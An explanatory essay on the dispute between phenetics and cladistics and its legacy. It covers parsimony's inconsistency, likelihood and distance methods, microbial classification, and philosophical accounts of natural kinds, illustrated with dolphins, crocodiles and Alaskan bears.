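Like pheneticists, cladists need a matrix, and filling it in requires judgements of homology. A bat's wing and a bird's wing are homologous as forelimbs, because both derive from the forelimb of a common ancestor, but not as wings, because that ancestor could not fly. A taxonomist who labels a column "wing" instead of "forelimb" therefore puts false evidence into the matrix. Some biologists distinguish a first judgement of homology, based on structure, from a second one based on the finished tree.

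Hennig and Schlee thought an old state was often easy to recognise, since it usually occurs widely outside the group. They thought it could be very difficult to tell an inherited new state from a convergent one, and they offered no universal rule for doing so. They advised relying more on complex structures, because simple changes and small differences of degree can easily arise twice, which is close to Mayr's argument about feathers. Experts therefore do some weighting by judgement before the computer starts counting.

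Cladists also have to decide how to record characters that depend on one another, such as a lizard's tail and the tail's colour. In *A new morphological phylogeny of Malacostraca*, Grams, Torres and colleagues (2025) investigated the effect of dependencies and implied weighting on 207 characters in 35 taxa of the group that includes crabs, shrimps and woodlice. Farris thought that characters of form were better described as summaries that the taxonomist puts together than as units that already exist in nature.

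The tree also doesn't determine which clades should have names. A fully branching tree of 98 bees contains 97 clades, and a classification that named them all would be unusable. Hennig gave the same rank to two clades that split from each other, and proposed setting ranks by age, so that a group that arose in the Carboniferous would be an order and one from the Miocene a genus. Brooks and colleagues report that many people considered this the weakest part of his theory. They preferred a convention that lets a taxonomist list several groups at one rank in the order they branched off. In one family of tapeworms, this convention removed the need for five names. Such conventions keep classifications short, but two cladists who agree on every branch can still publish different lists of taxa.

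### Reptiles and fish

The rule that every taxon must be a clade removed some familiar groups. Brower lists reptiles, invertebrates, protists and gymnosperm plants among them. Reptiles have a common ancestor, but they differ from birds and mammals mostly by keeping ancestral traits that those two groups changed. A cladist can either widen "reptile" to include birds or give up the name, and the same choice arises for "fish".

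Mayr and his allies objected that this gave up useful groups to satisfy a definition. They wanted "monophyletic" to cover any group with a single common ancestor, even if it left out some of that ancestor's descendants. Cladists replied that the boundary of such a group depends on someone's opinion about how much a lineage must change to be excluded. If feathers and flight exclude birds from the reptiles, losing all four legs might exclude snakes too. A clade's boundary follows from the evolutionary tree, so biologists can correct it as they improve the tree.

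Farris also replied to the pheneticists' claim that similarity makes a classification more informative. He measured a classification by how briefly it can describe the characters, much as Wallace and Boulton had done for clusters. If the crocodile and the bird form a group, each of the ten new states needs one entry, under the group in which it arose. If the lizard and the crocodile form a group instead, characters 2 to 4 need two entries each, for a total of 13. These totals equal the lengths of the two trees. Mayr's complaint that cladists ignore how far birds have diverged is harder to answer from the names alone, but a tree with the changes marked on it shows six on the bird's branch and none on the crocodile's.

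Cladists have more trouble at the level of species. Suppose some lizards from the mainland colonize an island and become a new species, while the mainland population stays much as it was. The mainland species now consists of an ancestral population and some of its descendants, without the islanders, so it looks paraphyletic. Hennig's followers applied their rule only to taxa above species, which avoids the problem but also concedes that clades can't do all the work of classification. (Whether everyday words such as "fish" ought to follow the rule is a separate matter, since people don't use them only to talk about ancestry.)

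### Pattern cladistics

In the late 1970s some cladists in New York and London, including Gareth Nelson, Norman Platnick and Colin Patterson, began to argue that their method did not need evolution. Darwin had treated the arrangement of living things in groups within groups as important evidence for common descent. Platnick argued that biologists should work out the groups first and explain them afterwards, because groups based on an assumption of descent can't provide a fair test of theories about evolution.

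These pattern cladists reinterpreted Hennig's terms. For them, a shared derived character was one that defines a group within a larger group, whether or not anyone knows how it arose. A backbone is more general than feathers because every animal with feathers has a backbone, but many animals with backbones have no feathers. They also used embryos to judge which characters were more general, since general characters tend to appear earlier in development than specialized ones. A chick has the beginnings of a backbone well before it has feathers.

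Pattern cladists did not deny that evolution had happened, but they were easy to misunderstand. In a 1981 talk at the American Museum of Natural History, Patterson asked whether anyone could tell him one thing about evolution that was true. A creationist in the audience secretly taped the talk, and creationist publications quoted it for years, to Patterson's dismay.

The letter in Inference argues that denying that hierarchies are very strong evidence of common ancestors means rejecting evolution itself. That seems unfair to Platnick, who held that the hierarchy is better evidence of common ancestors if one finds it without assuming them. A more serious objection comes from biologists who use statistical models of evolution. They argue that parsimony contains assumptions about how characters change, and that pattern cladists have merely left them unstated. When characters conflict, a pattern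 cladist can say that the shortest tree is the simplest summary of them, but needs some further reason to expect that summary to match the order in which the lineages separated.

Parsimony will also produce a shortest tree for things that have no family tree, such as office chairs, but one can check how well a tree fits them. Chairs come with arms, with wheels, with both and with neither. When two characters occur in all four combinations, at least one of them must change more than once on any tree. Feathers and mammary glands occur in only three combinations, because no animal has both. A biologist can count the combinations without knowing anything about evolution, and the count does not depend on the rule used to choose trees.

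## What decided the dispute and what it left standing

Cladists and pheneticists competed to recover evolutionary history, to produce the classification that supports the most predictions, and to persuade other biologists to use their methods. The three contests had different outcomes. A method that recovers history well may not give the most predictive classification, and biologists may not adopt a method even if it does both well.

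### Organisms whose history is known

Biologists can only estimate the family tree of wild organisms, so they usually have to check one method's tree against another's. Sokal (1983), in *A Phylogenetic Analysis of the Caminalcules. I. The Data Base*, tried to avoid this problem by using the imaginary organisms from his 1966 article. His colleague Joseph Camin, a zoologist at the University of Kansas, had drawn these "Caminalcules". Camin traced each new animal from the drawing of its ancestor, so it inherited everything he did not deliberately change. Over 19 time periods, he produced 29 living species and 48 fossil ones.

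Sokal's laboratory scored the living species on 85 characters and clustered them by average linkage. Each of the five resulting "genera" matched a single branch of Camin's tree, although the branches had begun at very different times. Clustering by overall similarity had recovered the main groups without using any information about ancestry.

It was a fairly easy test. Camin never stated his rules explicitly, and he may have drawn the kinds of groups a zoologist expects to see. A phenogram based on distances arranged the species differently, but Sokal preferred one based on correlations, partly because it agreed better with the groups that taxonomists formed by eye. He did check that the amount of convergence, among other properties, fell within the range he found in 19 published data sets.

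In 1992 David Hillis and colleagues reported a test on real organisms. They grew bacteriophage T7, a virus that infects bacteria, with a chemical that causes mutations. According to a Macmillan biology textbook, they split a single culture into two lines, one of which became the outgroup. Further splits gave nine lineages in all. The researchers mapped where 34 enzymes cut the viruses' DNA and used the maps to build trees by five methods. All five, including parsimony and the pheneticists' average linkage, gave the right branching order. But the lineages had split at regular intervals, which particularly suits average linkage because it works best when every lineage changes at the same rate.

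Sousa, Zé-Zé and colleagues (2008), in *Exploring tree-building methods and distinct molecular data*, repeated the experiment with a harder tree that had 14 final lineages and branches of very uneven length. The only methods that recovered the true tree from the DNA sequences were those that assume equal rates of change, such as average linkage, and those that compare how often short strings of DNA letters occur. Parsimony and the newer statistical methods that most biologists now prefer both failed. A statistical test on the same sequences rejected the assumption of equal rates, even though methods that rely on it had succeeded.

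The choice of characters also affected how accurate the trees were. Sousa and colleagues scored each tree by how many of its internal branches differed from the true ones, from 0 for a perfect match to 22. Trees built from all the enzyme cutting sites scored between 2 and 6. Those built without the sites of one enzyme, Sau3AI, scored between 0 and 3, and those built from Sau3AI sites alone scored between 4 and 10. The T7 genome has many sequences one mutation away from a Sau3AI site, so different lineages could easily gain the same site independently.

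### When more data makes parsimony worse

Felsenstein (1978), in *Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading*, used mathematics instead of viruses. He considered a tree on which species A is closest to B and C to D, with a short branch joining the two pairs. Each character has two states, and a change in either direction is equally likely. The probability of a change is *p* on the long branches to A and C, and *q* on the other three branches.

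Parsimony prefers the tree that needs the fewest changes, so the only characters that affect its choice are those that divide the species two and two. If *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.05, Felsenstein's equations give these frequencies:

| Species that share a state | Share of characters | Tree they support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A with B, and C with D | 4.1% | The true tree |
| A with C, and B with D | 7.9% | A wrong tree |
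| A with D, and B with C | 2.3% | Another wrong tree |

The other 85.7 percent of characters fit all three trees equally well. A biologist with a thousand characters should therefore expect about 41 that support the true tree and 79 that support the tree pairing A with C. The general formula for the difference is

$$\text{true share} - \text{wrong share} = (1-2q)\,\big[\,q(1-q) - p^2\,\big]$$

If *q* is below one half, parsimony goes wrong when $p^2$ is greater than $q(1-q)$. In the example, $p^2$ is 0.09 and $q(1-q)$ is 0.0475. When *q* is small, the condition roughly means that the two long branches are more likely to both change than the short middle branch is to change. Parsimony then goes wrong because two separate changes to the same state look like one inherited change, a problem biologists call long-branch attraction.

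This can happen even when changes are infrequent. If *q* is 0.05, parsimony fails once *p* exceeds about 0.22, and if *q* is 0.01, it fails once *p* exceeds about 0.1. With a hundred characters, parsimony would still find the true tree by luck about one time in ten, but with a thousand it almost never would. Statisticians call a method consistent if its estimate is certain to approach the truth as data accumulate, and in these cases parsimony is inconsistent. This was awkward for cladists who had presented parsimony as a way of testing trees against evidence, because adding characters would make the wrong tree look better supported.

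The result did not support the pheneticists either, because average linkage also gets the same example wrong. B and D agree on about 86 percent of characters because neither has changed much, while A and B agree on only 68 percent, so average linkage would join B to D first.

The result does not show how often real lineages meet these conditions. Felsenstein conceded that biologists hardly ever sample characters independently, and that characters hardly ever all follow the same probabilities. He let readers decide whether the conditions were so extreme that the result counted in parsimony's favour. But he wrote that a science of evolutionary trees "must consider its methods guilty until proven innocent", and he did not think parsimony's defenders could simply dismiss his model as unrealistic, since that would not show that parsimony worked under a realistic one.

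The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that one special case in which a method fails doesn't refute it, just as one in which it succeeds wouldn't justify it. He is right that a single case is little evidence of how well parsimony usually performs. But a single failure does refute the idea that parsimony needs no assumptions about evolution, because whether it works depends on how evenly the lineages have changed.

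### The turn to likelihood and Bayesian methods

Felsenstein's preferred alternative was maximum likelihood. A biologist chooses a model of how characters change and calculates how probable the observed data would be on each tree. Suppose that pattern *i*, such as "A and C share one state, B and D the other", has probability $P_i$ on tree *T* with change probabilities $\theta$, and that $n_i$ characters show it. The likelihood is

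$$L(T,\theta) = \prod_i P_i(T,\theta)^{\,n_i}$$

A computer finds the values of $\theta$ that make *L* largest for each tree, and picks the tree with the largest *L*. The 79 characters that pair A with C count against the true tree under parsimony, but under likelihood they are what the true tree would produce if A and C had long branches. The wrong tree can also produce many characters of this kind, but no set of change probabilities lets it match the frequencies of all the patterns, so with enough data the true tree has the largest *L*.

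Farris had shown in 1973 that parsimony could itself be a maximum likelihood method, if one estimates the states of all the ancestors along with the tree. Felsenstein answered that every new character then adds unknown ancestral states, so the number of unknowns grows with the data. In such situations, maximum likelihood can easily be inconsistent.

DNA made it easier to write down a model. The simplest, which Jukes and Cantor published in 1969, assumes that the four DNA letters are equally common and that each is equally likely to change into any other. Later models drop these assumptions. In 1981 Felsenstein published the first practical algorithm for calculating the likelihood of a large tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes likelihood methods as now the most commonly used in the field.

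Bayesian methods use the same kind of model but give a probability for each tree:

$$P(T,\theta \mid \text{data}) = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid T,\theta)\;P(T,\theta)}{P(\text{data})}$$

The biologist has to supply $P(T,\theta)$, the probabilities before seeing the data, and critics objected that there was no agreed way to choose them. For a long time the calculation was also impossible. In the 1990s three groups independently found a way to approximate it, using programs that move among the possible trees and spend more time on the more probable ones. In *Bayesian inference of phylogeny and its impact on evolutionary biology* (2001), Huelsenbeck, Ronquist and colleagues thought the approach promising for large trees, complex models of evolution and detecting traces of natural selection.

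Both approaches depend on the model. Felsenstein admitted in 1978 that biologists would hardly ever have one they could believe, and he later wrote that with the wrong model "there are few guarantees". The viruses of Sousa and colleagues illustrate this. In 2016 the editors of the journal *Cladistics* still expected contributors to analyse their data by parsimony, which they thought had strong philosophical support. They did not accept inconsistency as a reason to reject parsimony, because any method can give inaccurate results for a given data set. That is true, but a biologist who states a model can at least compare it with the data and replace it if it fits badly.

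### Which classification carries more information?

Pheneticists had claimed that their classifications would support the most predictions. From 1977 Farris and his allies argued that cladistic classifications were better by this standard too. Rohlf and Sokal reanalysed the evidence and found it flawed, as they had Mickevich's study of stability. In 1981 Sokal and Rohlf re-examined a cladistic study of shore bugs and their relatives in *Systematic Zoology*, and the same issue included a paper on these insects by Randall Schuh and Farris.

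The two sides were partly measuring different things. Farris counted the entries needed to describe the characters, while numerical taxonomists used the correlation between the original distances and the heights of the joins. The invented lizard, crocodile and bird give opposite results on the two measures:

| Closest pair | Entries needed | Correlation with the original distances |
| --- | --- | --- |
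| Crocodile and bird | 10 | 0 |
| Lizard and crocodile | 13 | 0.87 |

The cladists' grouping scores higher on Farris's measure, and the pheneticists' scores higher on the correlation. The correlation for the crocodile and the bird is exactly zero whatever the heights of the two joins. Which classification holds more information therefore depends on what the information is for.

Prediction doesn't clearly favour either side. If a zoologist had to guess an unrecorded character of the crocodile from another animal, the lizard would give the right answer for seven of the ten characters and the bird for only four. This favours the pheneticists, although most of the correct guesses are of characters that both animals lack. Descent is more useful for other questions. Birds and crocodiles both have four-chambered hearts, and extinct dinosaurs belong to the same clade, on the birds' side of the split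 from crocodiles. A palaeontologist can therefore infer that dinosaurs probably had four-chambered hearts too, even one that looked like neither a crocodile nor a bird. The inference could fail if birds and crocodiles evolved such hearts separately, and the tree shows where to look for evidence of that.

The studies of real organisms did not settle the dispute. Sokal objected in 1983 that every cladistic classification in them was only an estimate of the true tree, so a poor result might come from a poor estimate and a good result from luck.

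Much of the conflict disappears if biologists keep the lengths of the branches. On the tree that joins the crocodile to the bird, three changes separate the crocodile from the lizard, six separate it from the bird, and nine separate the lizard from the bird. These are exactly the original distances. The correlation of zero arose because a phenogram puts all living animals at the same height, so it cannot show that the bird's lineage changed more than the crocodile's. A tree with branch lengths shows this as well as the order of descent, so it holds both of the things that Mayr wanted in a classification. (The match is exact only because this matrix contains no convergence. With real data it is approximate.)

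### Who won?

In his 1988 history, David Hull treats the rival theories as separate, competing lineages of ideas, and in his account the cladists eventually won. This is broadly right for the naming of groups above the species level.

In *The Troubled Growth of Statistical Phylogenetics*, Felsenstein (2001) objected that historians like Hull tended to see only a struggle over classification. Many people developing statistical ways to infer trees belonged to neither side. They met the cladists at the annual Numerical Taxonomy conferences, which Sokal had convened. At the 1979 conference, at Harvard, the cladists sat on the right of the auditorium and everybody else on the left, and each side groaned at the other's points. About six months later the cladists founded their own body, the Willi Hennig Society.

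By Felsenstein's account, the society's members were expected to accept a whole package of views, including the use of parsimony alone and hostility to molecular data. In the early 1980s he feared that the main journals were closing to outsiders, and he sent one paper overseas to avoid *Systematic Zoology*. The mood improved around 1990, after quarrels within the society had driven out many younger members, who kept their commitment to clades but were free to choose their methods on practical grounds. Felsenstein openly took sides in the dispute, so his list of what cladists believed is best read as one side's caricature. His central point is more reliable. The argument over clusters and clades gave way to one over whether trees should be inferred statistically, and the strict defenders of parsimony became a minority in that later argument.

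Sterner and Lidgard's 2018 article, which Kranke quotes, found that the schools shared steps in their computations and made progress by borrowing from each other. Sterner and Lidgard reject the picture of two isolated theories competing until one was abandoned. For example, Camin and Sokal published the first parsimony algorithm in 1965, which grew out of their work on the Caminalcules. According to Felsenstein, the two men took up parsimony partly to prove how inaccurate it would be, but it became the cladists' characteristic method.

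Kranke adds that much of the modern field came from neither school. The pioneers of molecular trees included the biochemists Emanuel Margoliash and Walter Fitch, the physical chemist Margaret Dayhoff, and L. L. Cavalli-Sforza and A. W. F. Edwards, who worked on human populations. None of them had trained as a taxonomist, and at first most did not know about the dispute. Sneath and Sokal nevertheless described this work in their 1973 book as if it were part of numerical taxonomy.

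These accounts are compatible if one separates the schools' rules from their techniques. The cladists' rule for naming groups prevailed, but the techniques biologists now use to find those groups come from several sources, and some would have been familiar to a pheneticist in 1960.

### Distances after phenetics

Average linkage is still in the textbooks. Kranke shows that biologists kept the calculation but now read the resulting diagram as an evolutionary tree, provided all lineages have changed at a roughly constant rate. If they have, the most similar pair is also the most closely related, and Hennig's objection to grouping by old states no longer applies.

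Other distance methods do not need constant rates, but they need a better measure of distance than a count of mismatches. If a character changes twice between two species, it may return to its original state, and the count then misses both changes. Under Felsenstein's two-state model, a biologist can correct for such hidden changes. If *d* is the share of characters on which two species differ, the corrected distance is

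$$D = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-2d)$$

The corrected distance between two species is the sum of the lengths of the branches between them on the tree. To find the right tree for four species, the biologist divides them into two pairs in each possible way and adds the distances within the pairs. The correct division has the smallest total, because the paths between paired species never cross the middle branch. The totals for the example where parsimony failed are as follows.

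| Pairs | Total of raw mismatches | Total of corrected distances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A with B, C with D | 0.64 | 1.02 |
| A with C, B with D | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| A with D, B with C | 0.68 | 1.13 |

The raw mismatches give the same wrong tree as parsimony, while the corrected distances give the true one. Both columns come from the same comparisons between pairs of species, but the corrected distances also use a model of how the similarities arose. Pheneticists had wanted to leave such models out of classification. The correction would be wrong if the model were wrong, and likelihood depends on its model in the same way.

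In 1967 Fitch and Margoliash built a distance tree by comparing the protein cytochrome c across species. It placed turtles closer to birds than to snakes, which they listed as an anomaly. Most molecular studies since, including very large genomic ones, have found that turtles are the closest living relatives of the group that contains birds and crocodiles. A single protein was weak evidence, and the result may have been partly luck, but anatomists with good fossils and living turtles to examine had long favoured other placements.

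### Bacteria and borrowed genes

The similarity approach has lasted best in microbiology. Bacteria have few visible features and few useful fossils, so microbiologists had little evidence of their descent until they could compare molecules. In 1969 Carl Woese began to sequence the RNA of ribosomes, the structures in which cells make proteins. In 1977 he and George Fox announced that some supposed bacteria, now called archaea, were as distant from the rest as animals and plants are from bacteria. Woese and Fox found this deep division of life using a similarity coefficient based on how many short RNA fragments two organisms shared.

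Microbiologists have since built evolutionary trees for the larger groups, but they commonly define species by a similarity threshold. Two bacteria count as one species if the DNA they share is at least about 95 percent identical. In surveys of soil or seawater, researchers have often sorted ribosomal gene sequences into operational taxonomic units at 97 percent similarity. Both thresholds are horizontal lines across a phenogram. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rule that every taxon must be a clade has met more resistance in the classification of microbes than in other parts of biology.

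Part of the reason is that bacteria can acquire genes from organisms that are not their parents. An antibiotic resistance gene, for example, can pass between distantly related bacteria on a small loop of DNA. A tree built from a gene that a bacterium's ancestors acquired this way may place the bacterium in a different group than a tree built from one of its other genes. Each tree can be a correct history of its gene. Methods that combine many characters into one tree usually assume that all the characters share a history, which is not true here.

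Every bacterial cell comes from the division of an earlier cell, so there is a single tree of cells. But that tree may describe the history of only some of a bacterium's genes, and the genes it acquired from other organisms may be the ones that make it dangerous or useful. Biologists often rely on genes that seldom move between organisms, such as those for ribosomal RNA. This is reasonable, but it requires weighting characters by a judgement about how they evolve, much as Mayr recommended. Classifying by overall similarity avoids that judgement but mixes the genes' different histories, because each acquired gene makes the bacterium more similar to the donor's relatives.

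Gene transfer is much less of a problem for the vertebrates the schools mostly argued about. Descent therefore identifies the crocodile's relatives more clearly than those of many bacteria.

### Does classification still matter?

Once biologists could publish and share trees, they had less need to infer evolutionary history from a list of names. An ecologist who wants to know whether two traits evolved together can use the tree directly, whether or not taxonomists call birds reptiles. Felsenstein concluded that it was "nearly irrelevant" how taxonomists then used the trees. He later announced that he had founded a fourth school of classification, the "It-Doesn't-Matter-Very-Much" school, and said that systematists had already joined it by their behaviour.

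Franz (2005) tried to measure that behaviour in *On the lack of good scientific reasons for the growing phylogeny/classification gap*. He examined 306 articles with new evolutionary trees from four journals between 1980 and 2004. In 145 of them, the researchers did not revise any classification. Franz called the count subjective, but he agreed with Felsenstein that the trend was real.

Franz did not think researchers should revise the evolutionary tree without revising the names. People need names to discuss its branches, and most of those names come from older classifications. Biologists outside the field look up organisms by name, as do conservation scientists using large databases, so they may assume nothing has changed if the names stay the same. Franz also suspected that some researchers avoided naming new groups because they could not describe them. A computer may find strong support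 for a clade in thousands of small DNA differences, none of which would help anyone recognise a member.

Felsenstein seems right that the tree can replace the classification in research on evolution, but Franz also seems right that it cannot replace the vocabulary. Franz's remedy for names whose meaning changes was to attach an author and a date to each use. In 2000, for example, Keller redefined the ant tribe Ectatommini, which Lattke had studied in 1994, keeping the name but moving several genera into or out of the tribe. A database that records "Ectatommini according to Lattke" and "Ectatommini according to Keller" as separate entries can show which ants each researcher meant.

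## Criteria for a category that is not arbitrary

A database can record which ants Lattke and Keller each meant by "Ectatommini", but it can't show whose group is better. Philosophers discuss what makes one group better than another in their work on natural kinds. Roughly, a natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is organised and not just what people want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* treats the chemical elements as the standard example. At the other extreme is "animals born on a Tuesday", a category mentioned in *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks* (Franklin-Hall, 2014). Almost everyone agrees about these two cases, but philosophers disagree about what separates them.

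### Predicting what nobody has examined

In the 1950s, well before he attacked similarity, Goodman asked what makes a category projectible, meaning that its known members are a sound basis for predictions about the others. Copper is projectible because a chemist who finds that one sample conducts electricity can expect the next to conduct it too. The class of white things, an example from John Stuart Mill, is not projectible, because snow, salt and swans have little in common besides their colour.

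Projectibility has the advantage that anyone can test it. Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the elements by atomic weight and chemical behaviour, and in 1871 he used this arrangement to predict that an undiscovered element similar to aluminium would be about 5.9 times as dense as water. Chemists discovered gallium four years later, and it has that density. Mendeleev recognised good categories without knowing about the protons and electrons that make their members alike.

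Goodman's "grue" shows the difficulty. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so past observations support both words equally, although they lead to different predictions about the next emerald. Goodman preferred the word that people had used in more past predictions. This excludes "grue", but it also favours old categories over new ones, so it would have favoured continuing to class whales as fish.

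W. V. Quine suggested, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Evolution quotes Quine on evolving similarity*, that people are born with a sense of similarity that natural selection has fitted to the world. This would explain why "green" seems natural to people and "grue" doesn't. But natural selection only had to make human judgements good enough for survival, and a hunter could do well without knowing that a dolphin's heart resembles a horse's. In Quine's account, science gradually replaces the inborn sense of similarity with standards drawn from theories.

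Some biologists also recognize groups that prediction alone would not justify. Ereshefsky and Reydon, in *The Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds*, give the example of a population cut off from the rest of its species. Its members may stay overwhelmingly similar to their relatives for a long time, so a single category would predict their features just as well. Biologists who want to name the branches of the evolutionary tree still count two species.

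### A mechanism that holds the features together

A category may have predicted well so far by luck. The philosopher Richard Boyd wanted a reason to expect its predictions to keep succeeding, and proposed that many natural kinds are "homeostatic property clusters". In such a kind, mechanisms cause a set of features to occur together often. The name compares these mechanisms to the ones that keep a body's temperature steady.

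Boyd's account suits biological species, which are hard to define strictly. An albino tiger with three legs is still a tiger. No single feature is necessary, but interbreeding, inheritance and a shared way of life keep most tigers alike. Knowing the mechanism behind a cluster also helps people predict when it will break up. A doctor who knows that a bacterium causes a set of symptoms, and not just that they occur together, can expect an antibiotic to relieve all of them.

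Slater argues in *Natural Kindness* (2015) that mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient. Every up quark, one of the particles that make up protons, has the same charge, spin and mass. As far as anyone knows, no mechanism holds these properties together, and it may simply be a fundamental law that they co-occur. Water's molecular structure explains its other properties, but it is odd to call that structure a mechanism that maintains them.

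Slater therefore requires only that the cluster be stable, for whatever reason. This covers both quarks and tigers, and it fits the practice of microbiologists, who according to Ereshefsky and Reydon choose genetic markers because they pick out stable and recognisable groups, not because they reveal causes. But stability is harder to judge without a mechanism. Someone who has seen a cluster persist in a hundred situations may not know whether it will persist in the next.

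### Common origin and the chemical elements

The cladists' criterion was common origin. The blog post *Philosophy as forgetting, and index characters* (2009) argues that the logician John Venn meant something similar by "natural kind" when he introduced the phrase in 1866. On this reading, a kind was natural if a common cause gave all its members some set of properties.

"Common cause" can mean a shared ancestor or the same type of cause operating separately in each member of a category. Carbon atoms have a common cause in the second sense. Most carbon-12 forms inside stars, where helium nuclei fuse, while carbon-14 forms in the Earth's upper atmosphere, when neutrons produced by cosmic rays strike nitrogen. These atoms do not descend from a common carbon atom, yet they form the same kinds of bonds. Each has six protons, which hold six electrons in a neutral atom, and the arrangement of the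 electrons governs how the atom bonds.

Some philosophers hold that structure of this sort is all that defines a chemical kind, a view that an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* calls microstructuralism. Whether or not that is right for every chemical, carbon is as good a category as any in science, so a good category does not need a shared ancestry. A shared origin is not enough for a good category either. Gold and uranium atoms can form in the same collision of neutron stars, but they are different elements with different properties.

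Franklin-Hall notes that accurate reproduction helps explain why features cluster in organisms but not why they cluster in atoms. This is presumably because organisms are more complex. Carbon's chemistry follows from a few physical facts, so atoms with the same chemistry can form independently many times. A dolphin depends on a vast number of details that could have been otherwise, and copying is the only known way for two animals to share nearly all of them.

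### The genome as a common cause

Davis's essay *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* uses this to argue for grouping dolphins with mammals. An imaginary opponent in the essay grants that dolphins and horses are related but calls defining words by ancestry an arbitrary aesthetic choice. Davis replies that evolution really happened and left a pattern in living things that a good predictor can use.

The argument uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects. An animal's genome stands at the root, and arrows lead from it to the blowhole, the flippers and the rest of the body. Somebody who sees a blowhole can infer that the animal is probably a dolphin, and so that it probably has flippers. But somebody who already knows that the animal has dolphin DNA learns nothing more about its blowhole by looking at its flippers. In symbols, if *B* is the state of the blowhole, *F* the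 state of the flippers and *G* the genome, then

$$P(B, F \mid G) = P(B \mid G)\,P(F \mid G)$$

The two features are independent given the genome, because the genome was the reason they were correlated. Davis thinks this explains more than saying that dolphins form a cluster in a space of features, because it does not assume the dimensions of that space.

Knowing an animal's species also helps predict features that nobody has looked at yet. A complicated organ needs many genes, and each useful new gene has to spread through the species before natural selection can favour another that depends on it. Members of a species therefore share nearly all of their complex machinery. This is why anatomists can say that "the" adult human skeleton has 206 bones without counting everybody's. People first noticed dolphins without counting their bones, but Davis is confident that nearly all members of a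 given dolphin species have the same number.

The equation holds only if nothing else links the two features, as Davis says. Age is one such link, because an older dolphin has both larger flippers and a larger blowhole than a calf. This is easy to fix by adding age to the graph.

A more serious problem is that the equation supports the category "dolphin" much more directly than the category "mammal". Only about 2 percent of mammal species have flippers, but every mammal species with a blowhole has them. Blowholes and flippers therefore remain strongly linked among mammals, as they do among finned swimmers, so independence gives no reason to prefer one of these broad categories to the other. The case for "mammal" has to rest on the other half of Davis's argument, that inheritance from a common ancestor lets us predict many unexamined features from the category.

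### Testing "finned swimmer" against "mammal"

A fair test should leave out the features that people used to define either category. If body shape, fins and life in water define "finned swimmer", and mammary glands and the small bones of the middle ear define "mammal", the test should use the dolphin's other features. Davis mentions warm blood and sleeping with half the brain at a time, and an anatomy textbook lists more.

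| Feature | Dolphin | Salmon and sharks | Horses and monkeys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breathing | Lungs | Gills | Lungs |
| Body temperature | Warm | Mostly cold | Warm |
| Main heart chambers | Four | Two | Four |
| Nucleus in mature red blood cells | No | Yes | No |
| Diaphragm | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neck bones | Seven | No distinct neck | Seven |
| Hair | Almost none | None | Fur |
| Lens of the eye | Nearly round | Nearly round | Flatter |
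| Sleep with half the brain at a time | Yes | Not known | No |

"Mammal" predicts the dolphin correctly on six of the nine features and "finned swimmer" on two. Neither predicts how dolphins sleep.

The score depends on who writes the list. An engineer who studies swimming might list the drag on the body, the shape of the wake and how the tail produces thrust, and "finned swimmer" would then easily score highest. The ugly duckling theorem rules out counting every possible feature as a remedy. A random sample of DNA would be harder to manipulate, and on nearly all of the genome the dolphin is far closer to the horse than to the salmon. But DNA is inherited, so using it would bias the score too, in favor of categories based on descent.

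Still, the two categories differ in how widely they succeed. Dolphins and sharks are alike mostly because of the physical demands of moving and seeing in water, and the likeness does not extend to blood, breathing or the care of young. Dolphins and horses are alike in one organ after another, including organs with no obvious connection to milk or hearing. Davis's title refers to the fact that common ancestry (blood) produces similarity in many more respects than a common habitat (water) does.

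### People with other purposes

Davis's imaginary opponent then asks why anyone watching a nature documentary should care about blood cells. That viewer may find a word for all the finned swimmers more useful than one that groups lungfish with lampreys and leaves out sea turtles. A cook likewise cares whether a fruit tastes good on a dessert pizza, not whether it has the anatomy of an apple.

Davis answers with the example of an injured ankle. A runner who only wants the pain to stop may have no interest in anatomy, but a sprain and a stress fracture need different treatment, so the runner benefits when other people distinguish them rather than using one word for both. Davis makes the same point about bacterial and viral infections, which can cause similar symptoms, though antibiotics work only on the bacterial ones. On this view, a common language should follow the distinctions made by people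 who have something at stake, and others can ignore the ones they don't need.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks practical purposes require only surface features, but it doesn't show that descent is always the cause that matters. Someone designing an underwater robot has a lot at stake, and the relevant causes are the forces that water exerts on a moving body. The dolphin's ancestry explains why it breathes air, but not why it has the same streamlined shape as a shark. Davis accepts that people sometimes want words such as "tree" for the products of convergence, and asks only that they notice which predictions the words support.

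Other philosophers make purposes part of the criterion. John Dupré has long argued that science and ordinary language classify organisms in different and often equally legitimate ways. Taylor (2019), in *Whales, fish and Alaskan bears*, compares a school photographer, who groups children by height, with a school cook, who groups them by diet. Neither grouping is the correct one. Taylor rejects a classification only if it fails to serve the interest it was meant for, or if a rival serves that interest better. Astrologers, for example, count the Sun and the Moon as planets to predict people's lives, and Taylor rejects this category because the predictions fail.

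The approach works especially well for the bears on three Alaskan islands, which descend from female polar bears and male brown bears and can breed with both. A biologist who wants to know how the island bears came to have brown fur and polar bears' mitochondrial DNA, which passes down the female line, needs a group that includes them along with polar bears and brown bears. For studying adaptation to life on the Arctic ice, a biologist needs a group that excludes the island bears.

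The weakness of this criterion is that some purposes are silly. Franklin-Hall imagines people whose only aim is to pick out three particular ceiling fans and a geranium. A category with exactly those four members would serve them perfectly, but it is hard to believe it would be a natural kind.

Ereshefsky and Reydon deal with this by also requiring that a classification achieve its aims because of some aspect of the world, not merely because of what people think or decide. "Canadian permanent resident" fails this requirement because the Canadian government decides who belongs. Synthetic chemicals meet it because chemists can be wrong about how these chemicals behave.

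Ereshefsky and Reydon also conclude that phenetics failed by its own standard, because its supporters wanted classifications free of theory but needed theory to choose the characters. That seems right about this one aim, but Sneath also wanted a classification that supported many predictions, and phenetics did much better at that. The verdict therefore depends on which of a school's aims one counts. In *Philosophy without natural kinds*, Ludwig (2023) replied that Ereshefsky and Reydon's account is a fruitful way to study scientific classification but doesn't work as a general theory of natural kinds. Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'*, also gives up on a general theory and recommends studying each kind together with the human aims behind it.

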